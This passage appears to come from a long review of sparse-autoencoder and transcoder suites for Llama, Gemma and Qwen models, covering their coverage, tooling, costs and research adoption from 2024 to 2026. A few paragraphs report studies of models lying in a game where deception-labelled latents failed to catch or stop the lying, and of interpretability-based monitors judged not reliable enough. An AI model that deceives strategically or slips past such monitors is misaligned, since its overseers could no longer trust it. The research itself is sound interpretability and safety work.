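So Llama Scope recovers a mechanism that the model uses, which is better evidence for the suite than any label score. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, removing the loose matches along with the close ones lowers accuracy by a further 45 points. This casts doubt on their dismissal of the loose matches as products of incomplete training. The loose matches might act as a backup that matters only when the close ones are removed.

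Width is the main practical consideration when choosing a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against any with an expansion factor below 4. Their remarks on other architectures imply that they mean the number of latents divided by the number of neurons, not by the size of the activation vector. Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B (1.8) and Llama Scope's narrow set (2.3) are therefore too narrow. Llama Scope's wide set and Meta's set (9.1 each) meet the threshold, as do the skip transcoders for both families. The advice is a reason to prefer Llama for work on larger models, and a reason against using the Gemma transcoders that circuit-tracer users have had from the start.

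It also suggests that Meta's study lacked a control using graphs built from Llama's own neurons. Zhao and colleagues' classifier used counts, strengths and graph shapes, and almost no information about what individual latents mean. Neuron graphs would supply the same kinds of numbers without 32 trained transcoders. If they predicted errors equally well, the transcoders' main contribution would be to the two interventions, which required a latent the team could recognise as representing multiplication.

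## Which models studies used from 2024 to 2026

Meta's study shows that one well-funded laboratory still chose Llama in 2026, but not what other researchers chose. Research could hardly have moved from Llama to Gemma 2 in mid-2024, because there was little work on Llama SAEs yet. Early papers on SAEs and transcoders mostly used small models such as Pythia and GPT-2 Small. EleutherAI's first SAEs for Llama 3 came out at most fifteen weeks before Gemma Scope, because Meta released Llama 3 only on April 18, 2024. It makes more sense to ask which family researchers chose once both had public SAEs, and whether their choice changed later.

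Nobody appears to have published a count of SAE studies by model and year. The available numbers are citations, downloads and likes, which are weak, indirect evidence of which models studies used.

### What the counts measure

Papers often cite a suite without using it. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and two later suites as earlier or parallel work, but train their own SAEs. Gemma Scope came out three months before Llama Scope and was the first open suite of its size, so it would get more background citations even if both had the same number of users.

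Hugging Face lists eight model repositories that link to the Gemma Scope paper by Lieberum and colleagues, and one that links to the Llama Scope paper by He and colleagues. DeepMind split Gemma Scope into separate repositories by model and by site within the model, so its own uploads could account for most or all of the eight.

Download counts would be more informative, but Hugging Face doesn't track them for several of the most important repositories. These include Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, which holds the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B instruct; Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXM-8x*, which is part of Llama Scope; and Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the landing page for DeepMind's newer suite. We therefore can't compare downloads of the main suites using these pages.

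The counts for Goodfire's two SAEs come from a Hugging Face activity page from early February 2025, the 70B model card from April 2025 and Goodfire's organisation page from September 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent downloads, Llama 3.3 70B SAE | 17 | 5 | 55 |
| Recent downloads, Llama 3.1 8B SAE | 25 | No figure | 64 |
| Total likes, Llama 3.3 70B SAE | 28 | No figure | 39 |
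| Total likes, Llama 3.1 8B SAE | 35 | No figure | 43 |

Both SAEs were downloaded more 20 months after release than in their first month. This is mild evidence that people did not abandon them, but the counts are small and erratic, as the 5 downloads on Goodfire's model card show. One person could add a dozen downloads by setting up a series of rented machines, or none by working from a saved copy for a year.

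Likes are even less useful as a measure of continuing work. About 70% of the 70B SAE's likes and 80% of the 8B SAE's came within 25 days of release, so they mostly reflect interest in the launch. Gemma Scope's landing page had 162 likes in May 2025, and Llama Scope's had 26 in June 2026. Google had about 13,100 followers on the site and OpenMOSS had 865 on those respective dates, so a sixfold lead in likes is not surprising given that Google's audience was fifteen times larger.

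### The two benchmarks of 2025

Benchmarks are better evidence because they determine what later researchers have to run. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench around more than 200 SAEs of eight designs, which they had trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Someone with a new design could train an SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and immediately compare it with the published ones.

Doing the same on Llama 3.1 8B would have required training the comparison SAEs as well, 48 in total for eight designs at six sparsity levels. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed, this would have taken 24 days on one A100.

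The other main benchmark, AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. It uses the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For steering, a language model rates each answer on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

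AxBench is tied to Gemma Scope by its concepts as well as its choice of models. The concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each one has a matching latent in the Gemma SAE. To run the benchmark with Llama Scope, a researcher would first have to find a suitable latent for each concept, and a poor score could simply mean that the search had failed.

In 2025, Gemma 2 became the usual choice for papers about SAE methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* took its interpretability test from SAEBench and its steering test from AxBench, and trained its 90 SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen model. Chanin's reliability study of SAEBench also used a Gemma Scope SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. SAEBench and AxBench are much less necessary for studying how one particular model behaves.

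In AxBench, SAEs were much worse than prompting at steering models, with an average score of 0.17 out of 2 against about 0.89. They were also worse at detecting concepts than the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the latents that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make a model express it. When they selected latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. The low steering score in AxBench therefore partly reflects the choice of latents, although finding the right ones takes work that prompting doesn't require.

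### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on SAEs and announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on them. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B instruct, including kinds of requests that were absent from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly. Probes on SAE latents fit the training examples but generalised less well to new kinds of requests. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

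The test is fair for anyone who wants a low-compute monitor for a known problem. It is less informative about finding problems nobody has thought to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples and an SAE doesn't. DeepMind planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several.

The evidence that reduced confidence in SAEs is narrower than it looks because AxBench, DeepMind's test and the main probing experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues all used Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, and the last two had authors in common. Fewer people tested Llama SAEs, but that is no reason to think they would have done better, and Llama Scope failed the same probing test.

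### Studies that stayed with Llama

The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope covers just three layers of its base version. Anyone who wanted to study a larger chat model with a ready-made SAE had one practical option, Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. (Goodfire also published one for DeepSeek-R1, but that model has 671 billion parameters and is far harder to run.)

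In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to push models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped partway through an off-topic answer and started again, even though the steering was still active. Smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did this less often, so a study confined to Gemma 2 could easily have missed the effect. The team identified 26 latents in the 70B model that were more active during off-topic text, and setting them to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

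Other work on the 70B model relied on Goodfire's online service. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt used it to adjust latents labelled as related to deception and role-play. Suppressing them made the model claim subjective experience much more often, and strengthening them made such claims rare. This could mean that the model is less candid when it denies having experiences, but that interpretation depends on whether the labels are right.

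*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt automatic labels about deception. It put models in a game where lying helped them win, and examined SAEs for Llama 8B and 70B models as well as Gemma Scope. Latents with these labels were rarely active when the models lied, and steering more than 100 of them failed to prevent lying. These findings, which the team described as preliminary, weaken the case for reading the effect in the other study as evidence about honesty. They don't rule out that the effect is real, since a latent can change behaviour for reasons that its label doesn't mention.

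In December 2024, Goodfire also named Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation), Haize Labs (which tests AI systems for weaknesses) and the Japanese company Rakuten as users of its service. This early use doesn't show that any of them later downloaded the open weights.

Researchers also kept making SAEs for the 8B Llama model, such as Arditi and Chen's. When Neuronpedia added those in late 2025, it also added SAEs for a Qwen model and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the choice was no longer only between Llama and Gemma.

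### Gemma Scope 2

Nine months after deprioritising SAE research, DeepMind released a second suite, with SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, the successor to Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, December 19, 2025). In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were motivated by a "surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models behave and to analyse circuits. This is their impression rather than a count, but they had little reason to invent it after deciding to do less SAE research themselves. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's team repeated that fundamental work on SAEs was no longer a priority and hoped the suite would still be useful to others.

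The new suite covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruct versions. Every layer has SAEs at the three usual sites, each at two widths (16K and 256K) and two sparsity levels. The five sizes have 188 layers between them, so this part of the release alone contains

$$188 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 4{,}512 \text{ SAEs}$$

compared with just over 2,000 in all of Gemma Scope. Every layer also has transcoders, with and without the skip connection. At four depths in each model, DeepMind trained a wider range of sizes and sparsity levels, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents.

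Several of the changes correct weaknesses in the first suite. DeepMind can now set the sparsity directly, because it replaced the fixed penalty per active latent with one that depends on a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,c\,\big(\|\mathbf{z}\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Here $c$ is a scaling constant that depends on the target. If the target is 50, an SAE with 80 active latents gets the same penalty as one with 20, so training pushes the count towards 50 from both sides. Users who compare layers no longer have to search the folders for SAEs with similar L0s.

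A second penalty discourages latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which were part of the reason Goodfire avoided JumpReLU in 2024. DeepMind also used a version of Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one already covers the case. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a latent for snakes does. It is less clear whether Matryoshka training also yields directions that match the true features more closely, since Matryoshka SAEs recovered few of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

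The biggest improvement for many users is in the instruct SAEs. DeepMind started with the base-model SAEs and trained them further on conversations. The prompts came from two public datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Goodfire had used, and the matching Gemma model generated the replies. DeepMind's 2024 instruct SAEs were not trained on real replies.

According to McDougall and colleagues, the release also includes SAEs trained with different random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at the selected layers. This lets outside researchers measure how much a DeepMind SAE varies between training runs, which they couldn't do with the first suite.

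DeepMind recommends the SAEs with 262,144 latents and medium sparsity for most work on behaviour. For circuits, it suggests that 16K transcoders may be the better choice because wide ones take so much computing. On Gemma 3 4B, a 16K transcoder has only 1.6 latents per neuron, well below the minimum of 4 that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend. Users of the larger models may not have enough computing power to build graphs they can trust. In the *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card, Google directs everyone else to the four selected layers, which have more widths and sparsity levels.

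Google's landing page, *gemma-scope-2*, had 70 likes by March 2026. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) presented Gemma Scope 2 to Neuronpedia's users in January, in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, had been teaching with the 2024 Gemma Scope and planned to switch its material to the new suite. Lieberum and colleagues had hoped in 2024 to make Gemma 2 the leading family for this kind of research, but less than 17 months later DeepMind was moving its users on to Gemma 3.

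### The Qwen suites

Two more suites followed in 2026, both for Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in May. Its SAEs use TopK, and those for Qwen3-8B include a set with 65,536 latents and $K=100$.

In June, another group at Alibaba introduced a separate suite for the instruct models. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and on the residual stream at layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B. They copied much of DeepMind's recipe, including JumpReLU and the same bandwidth of 0.001. The SAEs for the 1.7B model come in widths of 16K and 65K, with target L0s of 80 and 160. The weights had not yet been released in June, so the suite couldn't have influenced studies published in the first half of the year.

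The group trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which is an odd choice for instruct models. DeepMind and Goodfire had both switched to conversations for their latest chat-model SAEs. The group's only test on behaviour was a refusal experiment. It found latents that were active during a refusal of a hacking request and used selected ones to push the models towards refusing. It counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a garbled answer with such a phrase would count the same as a sensible refusal.

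On attention outputs, the 65K SAEs preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the 16K ones at the same sparsity. He, Wang and colleagues suspected that the wider SAEs were splitting stable features into less consistent pieces. OpenMOSS attributed the inactive latents in Llama Scope's wide attention SAEs to the low-rank structure of attention outputs, which could also explain this result. The same problem in two model families suggests that Llama Scope's weak attention SAEs were not simply the result of careless training.

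No one has released a comparable new suite of SAEs for a Llama model. Meta published its transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but that model dates from July 2024. OpenMOSS built Llama Scope 2 for a Qwen model, despite the name.

### What studies used in 2026

The table lists several 2026 studies and the SAEs or transcoders they used. Studies that included Llama are overrepresented, so the table doesn't show what share of all studies used each model family.

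| Study | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | EleutherAI, Llama Scope | Gemma Scope | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope | None |
| *Compositional Literary Primitives* | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope | None |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features* | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope | Not compared here |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | None |
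| Zhao and colleagues | Meta's own transcoders | None | None |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | None | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
| Chopra | None | Gemma Scope 2 | None |

Studies still regularly used Llama Scope in 2026, usually alongside a Gemma suite. The last two studies in the table used newer models and did not include Llama.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied why models judge the urgency of medical cases differently when they must pick a letter from A to D instead of answering freely. They gave 60 cases to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B in both formats. Multiple choice lowered the 4B model's accuracy by about 17 percentage points but raised the 12B model's by 10. Using Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, the team found that medical latents were active while the models read the case in either format but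 inactive when the models chose a letter. The latents active at that point mostly related to the layout of the question.

This places the difference near the choice of answer, at least for the latents the team examined. They tracked only three medical latents per layer, so other latents could have carried medical information. The SAEs also failed to capture a good deal of the models' activations, with reconstruction error of about 14% for the Gemma SAEs and 34% for the Qwen SAE, although the Qwen SAE was four times as wide. These figures come from different models and layers, so they can't be used to rank the suites, but the higher error makes an inactive latent weaker evidence that information is absent in Qwen.

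In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to examine what further training changes inside Gemma 3 1B. After the model was trained on a reasoning task, its activation vectors at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the corresponding latent values had a similarity of only 0.557. Chopra took this difference as a sign of hidden changes to specific concepts. Some of the drop is expected, however, because a small shift in the activations can switch many latents on or off by pushing them across their JumpReLU thresholds. Chopra used labels from Neuronpedia to find out what the affected latents represented.

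Researchers also kept using Gemma 2, which was convenient even for testing alternatives to SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, published an alternative based on independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. They fitted it on one million tokens, compared with the 4 billion that DeepMind used for its narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs.

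### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to popularise dictionary learning, from *Towards Monosemanticity* to attribution graphs. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proven difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already ran production monitors based on such tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

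The announcement is too recent to have affected which SAEs people use. DeepMind's change followed a direct comparison between SAEs and a simpler method on one task. Lindsey's reasons instead concern the larger goal that SAEs and attribution graphs were meant to serve, so they apply equally to Llama and Gemma.

Some researchers already use the newer tools alongside SAEs. In the triage study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues checked their findings with a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a written description. Its descriptions of the moment when the model chose a letter also referred to the layout of the question. They had access to an open version only for Gemma 3 12B, so they couldn't run this check on Qwen.

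## Why researchers chose Gemma 2

In 2025 Gemma 2 became the usual choice for papers about SAE methods, while Llama 3.1 8B more often appeared as a second model. There are six plausible explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope covers more layers, widths and sparsity levels | Studies that only need an SAE at every layer return to Llama after October 2024, while studies that vary width or sparsity stay with Gemma |
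| It came out three months before Llama Scope | Gemma's advantage fades, unless early work set a standard that later papers had to follow |
| It had better tools and teaching material | People who use Llama SAEs report trouble with them |
| Gemma 2 2B is small and cheap to run | Researchers prefer the 2B model to the 9B, and also use the smallest Llama |
| Its SAEs are better | Papers mention quality when they explain their choice, and independent tests favour Gemma |
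| An active team at DeepMind supported it | Early users have ties to DeepMind, and use drops when the team turns to other work |

### Reasons that researchers gave

Most methods sections name the models without explaining the choice. The clearest exception, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), supports the explanation that researchers chose Gemma 2 for Gemma Scope's coverage. It examined how well an SAE's errors can be predicted from its input activations. To study the effect of width and sparsity, it used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because Gemma Scope has the most SAEs for those layers. It left Llama Scope out of these experiments because that suite has only one L0 and two widths per layer. It used both suites to compare layers, which requires only one SAE per layer.

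Researchers also look for a wide choice of SAEs when they work with Llama. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mainly used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which exists only at layer 19. To vary the layer and the sparsity, the paper switched to Arditi and Chen's set, explaining that it offers variants missing from the standard release. That set has SAEs at seven layers and, at one of them, four values of $K$ from 32 to 256. For Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope alone supplied five layers and five sparsity levels, with L0s from 11 to 310.

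The availability of public SAEs also matters. *From Insight to Action* (2026), which selects training data using latents, relied on the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. It trained its own SAE only for Qwen3, citing the lack of public ones.

Researchers who add Llama to a Gemma study usually say they want a contrast. Luo and colleagues included it to see whether their results depended on scale and architecture. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* describes its pairing of the two suites as deliberate, since they differ in SAE type and language model but are similar in width and relative depth. These are good reasons to use two model families, but they don't explain why Gemma is so often the main one.

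*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* comes closer to explaining the choice. It aimed to audit the tools practitioners use, so it chose standard public models, SAEs and labels. In 2026 that meant Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2, with Llama Scope as the check. If researchers choose a suite because others use it, a suite with a small early lead can stay ahead for years.

None of these papers gives better SAEs as its reason for choosing Gemma.

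### A study that trained its own SAEs for Llama

*When Safety Speaks a Language*, an August 2026 study by Apoorva Upadhyaya and Sandipan Sikdar, searched three instruct models for latents associated with harmful answers in eight languages. It used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but trained new SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 60 in all. At first, this looks like evidence that Llama lacked public SAE coverage.

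Upadhyaya and Sikdar don't say why they chose Gemma 2, and they don't cite Llama Scope, which already had SAEs for the residual stream at all 32 Llama layers. Llama Scope's SAEs are for the base model, but this can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma SAEs they used are too. They justified using those SAEs by citing DeepMind's finding that base-model SAEs work on the instruct model, and He et al. had published a similar test for Llama.

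More likely, they were following Arditi, who had published training settings for both Llama and Qwen but SAEs for only seven layers of each. Applying those settings to every layer gave them similarly trained SAEs for two of their three models. They may also not have known about Llama Scope, in which case it lacked publicity rather than coverage. Using Gemma Scope as released saved them 42 more training runs, which would have taken three weeks on one A100 at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed.

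Differences between the SAEs complicate the study's main finding. In the last third of the layers, latents for harm and latents for language pointed in more similar directions in Llama and Qwen (average cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.34) than in Gemma (0.08 to 0.13 for six of the eight languages). The paper treats this as a difference between the models and does not identify its cause. But the Gemma SAEs also had a different activation function and different training text, and they were trained on a base model.

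Deleting five harm latents on Hindi prompts reduced harmful answers by 70% in Llama, 61% in Qwen and 31% in Gemma. Many of Llama's and Qwen's answers also drifted out of Hindi, while Gemma's stayed in Hindi. Gemma may represent safety and language separately, or deleting the Gemma Scope latents may have had less effect on the model. Training SAEs for Gemma with Arditi's settings would help distinguish these explanations.

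### Tools, tutorials and early access

*Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced Gemma 2 2B on July 31, 2024, the same day that DeepMind announced Gemma Scope. Anyone who downloaded the new model could therefore get SAEs for every layer immediately. Users of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released eight days earlier, waited 98 days for Llama Scope.

Neuronpedia's interactive demo was also ready that day, according to the announcement by Lieberum and colleagues. Lewis Smith of DeepMind had written a tutorial notebook, and the team published Mishax, a library it had used to adapt its own code to new Gemma models. The team's technical report credits three people at Neuronpedia with helping to make the demo, tools for researchers and teaching material, and lists open problems for others to work on.

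A few researchers had access even earlier. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso, thanked in the report as beta testers, later led the study of latents for known and unknown entities, which mainly used Gemma 2.

Other people then produced teaching material before Llama Scope existed. *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024), a notebook dated September 23, reproduces and extends parts of DeepMind's tutorial using pyvene, a Stanford library for reading and changing activations. *AxBench* (2025), with Wu as first author, followed four months later and takes its concepts from Gemma Scope's labels, 500 for each task. The team may have chosen Gemma Scope because they already knew how to use it, though the paper doesn't say so.

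The ARENA course also used Gemma Scope, as a footnote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms. Callum McDougall's exercises for the course, *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, had gained a much larger section on SAEs by October 13, 2024, 16 days before Llama Scope. Students learn to load public SAEs with SAELens and look up latents on Neuronpedia, and one case study covers training an SAE on Gemma 2B, the first-generation model. McDougall later became first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper.

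The Llama suites gained some of this support later.

| Support | Gemma Scope | Llama suites |
|---|---|---|
| Latents to browse on Neuronpedia | July 31, 2024, with a guided demo | Llama Scope by 2025; Goodfire's 70B SAE in late 2025 |
| Developers' tutorial or example notebook | July 31, 2024 | Goodfire's notebooks, January 2025 |
| Tutorial from outside the team | September 23, 2024 | Not listed on Llama Scope's Neuronpedia page |
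| SAELens | Added first | Llama Scope added later, with faults still reported in 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Gemma 2 2B from launch in 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B from launch; Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 |

On Neuronpedia's release page for Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, visitors can browse latents, search their labels and test their own text, but there is no guided introduction. The page for the newer Gemma suite, by McDougall and colleagues, links to a tutorial notebook and a demo, but still recommends the original 2024 demo for beginners because it is easier to follow.

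There was still demand for Llama. Neuronpedia said it added Llama 3.3 70B in late 2025 "by popular demand", in time for authors to answer reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In the same update, it refreshed the Gemma Scope labels and added the 27B model.

Hosted activation data saves researchers work. Zhang and colleagues needed the largest activation of each latent to decide how strongly to steer. They got these values from Neuronpedia for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but for EleutherAI's Llama 3 SAEs they had to run the model over a dataset and record them themselves.

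### Faults in loading Llama Scope

SAELens supported Gemma Scope well before Llama Scope. Safety CLI's copy of the library's changelog lists support for Gemma 2 under pull request 251 (a proposed code change). A later entry, numbered 397, lists a correction to the width that SAELens had recorded for Llama Scope's 128K SAEs.

That was a small mistake, but the activation scale has caused worse ones. OpenMOSS trained on rescaled activations, and the thresholds in the published files are set for that scale. If the raw activations at some layer are five times smaller than the rescaled ones, a latent that should score 0.30 would score about 0.06 on raw activations, ignoring biases, and a threshold of 0.169 would wrongly keep it off. If the software leaves out the threshold instead, nearly every latent with a positive score turns on.

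Luo and colleagues encountered both problems in SAELens version 6.44.2. In October 2026, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* reported that the conclusions of its Llama analysis held with and without the rescaling. But the reconstruction error was about 10,000 times the variance, so the paper attributed it to the loader and dropped those figures.

The paper also found about 1,500 latents active per token and concluded, probably mistakenly, that Llama Scope is much less sparse than Qwen-Scope. OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope for an L0 of 50, and other teams measured between 52 and 55. A missing threshold could easily explain an L0 thirty times too high. Readers who trusted the figure would think worse of Llama Scope because of a software fault.

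DeepMind had avoided this by folding the scaling constant $C$ into the published weights. This has a cost for anyone who wants to train the SAEs further, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. That requires going back to the training scale, and the published files don't include $C$. The paper estimated it for each layer from its own data, using the fact that the rescaled activations should have a mean squared length of 1:

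$$C_\ell = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}_\ell\|_2^2}$$

Far more people run SAEs than retrain them, so DeepMind's choice was the better one for most users.

The documented faults therefore make tools a credible part of the explanation. This evidence is somewhat one-sided because it comes from teams that persisted with Llama Scope. A team that gave up after a day of nonsensical activations and used Gemma instead would have had little reason to mention it.

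### Memory and computing costs

Gemma 2 2B has an obvious practical advantage. At 16-bit precision, which made a negligible difference in DeepMind's tests, each weight takes two bytes. The model has 2.6 billion parameters, so it needs 5.2 GB. A residual-stream SAE with 16,384 latents at each of its 26 layers adds

$$26 \times 2 \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 \times 2\text{ bytes} \approx 3.9\text{ GB}$$

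where the first 2 counts the encoder and decoder, and 2,304 is the size of the activation vector. The table does the same sum for the narrowest set that covers every layer of each model. For Llama 3.2 1B, it assumes the lightly documented set with 32,768 latents per layer.

| Model and SAEs | Model | SAEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32K at 16 layers | 2.5 GB | 4.3 GB | 7 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16K at 26 layers | 5.2 GB | 3.9 GB | 9 GB |
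| Gemma 2 9B, 16K at 42 layers | 18.5 GB | 9.9 GB | 28 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32K at 32 layers | 16.1 GB | 17.2 GB | 33 GB |

The Gemma 2 2B set fits on a free Google Colab processor with 15 GB of memory, while Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit there even without SAEs. Llama with its full set of SAEs is too big for a 24 GB graphics card, the most that many researchers have at their desks. Halving the width of the Llama SAEs would still leave the total at about 25 GB.

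Gemma 2 9B with its full set of SAEs doesn't fit on a 24 GB card either, so memory can explain why people chose Gemma 2 2B over Llama 3.1 8B, but not why Luo and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and others used the 9B model for their main results. Memory also matters less for the many studies that use one layer, since Llama 3.1 8B with a single 32K SAE needs under 17 GB. Even a study of every layer can load the SAEs one at a time, though more slowly, unless it has to run several together, as in circuit analysis.

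Resource limits affect some groups even on much larger hardware. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), a study of refusal in Gemma and Llama models, used an 80 GB A100 and still ran the models at 16-bit precision because of limited resources.

Small models save more compute for people who train SAEs, and someone developing a new method may need to train dozens. Reading activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B takes about 2 billion operations per token, compared with about 7 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. Training a 16K SAE brings the totals to about 2.5 and 7.8 billion, so a group can train three SAEs on Gemma with the compute needed for one on Llama.

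Gemma 2 2B's small size seems to have helped it mainly in combination with everything DeepMind released for it. Llama 3.2 1B did not become more popular with researchers, even though it is half the size and Meta released it less than two months later. It lacked a well-documented suite of sparse autoencoders with published comparisons.

### Did better SAEs or DeepMind's support decide it?

SAE quality is the weakest of the six explanations for why researchers chose Gemma 2. None of the researchers who gave reasons mentioned it, and independent tests can't separate the quality of the SAEs from the behaviour of the language models.

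Poor results on some measures don't seem to have put researchers off Gemma Scope. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes an early use of the suite, an attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B. The only SAEs available for that model were trained on the base version, so the paper tested them on both versions. Inserting an SAE raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the instruct model. The small difference supports using the SAE on the instruct model, but either increase means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by nearly 60%. Karvonen and colleagues later found that Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model scored close to zero on an unlearning test, whatever their width.

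Researchers use quality to choose among SAEs once they have picked a model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried four layers of Qwen3-8B and kept the one whose SAE had the lowest reconstruction error. Nobody appears to have compared Llama Scope and Gemma Scope this way before choosing a model, and differences between the models would have made the result hard to interpret.

DeepMind's support is a more plausible explanation for the first few months. Beta testers and DeepMind staff wrote several of the early studies, and the list of open problems included work that people later did, such as comparing SAE steering with other steering methods, as AxBench did, and studying what further training changes inside a model. These were obvious questions in 2024, so the list may have had little influence. It also included finding the algorithm for addition in Gemma 2 2B, but Shabalin and Piotrowski used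 an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B to test transcoders.

Researchers were still using Gemma 2 in late 2026, even though DeepMind had changed its priorities in March 2025, which suggests that they didn't depend on the team's continuing attention. DeepMind's support probably mattered mostly through things that outlasted it, such as the tutorials, the demo and the benchmarks that others built on Gemma Scope.

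### What happened after October 2024

From October 29, 2024, Llama Scope gave researchers SAEs for every layer of an 8B Llama model at all three sites. If they had chosen Gemma only because Gemma Scope covered every layer, at least some of them should then have returned to Llama as their main model.

Researchers did return to Llama, but mostly as a secondary model. In February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues put their Gemma 2 9B results in the main text and the Llama replication in an appendix. In July 2026 Luo and colleagues divided their results the same way. That month, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) made more use of Llama, analysing SAEs hosted on Neuronpedia for six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek reasoning model built on it. But to compare activation functions on the same model, it used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, for which other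 researchers had published BatchTopK SAEs.

Six studies from October 2026 show how varied the choices had become. Two are the study of further training and the one on text detectors. A third, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), examines how latents combine. The other three are about SAE methods: *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), *Shaped SAEs* (2026) and *ScopeSAE* (2026).

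| Study | Models used | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders* | Gemma 2 2B | Trained its own; Gemma Scope for comparison |
| *Shaped SAEs* | Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 Small | Trained its own |
| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* | Gemma 2 | Gemma Scope, trained further |
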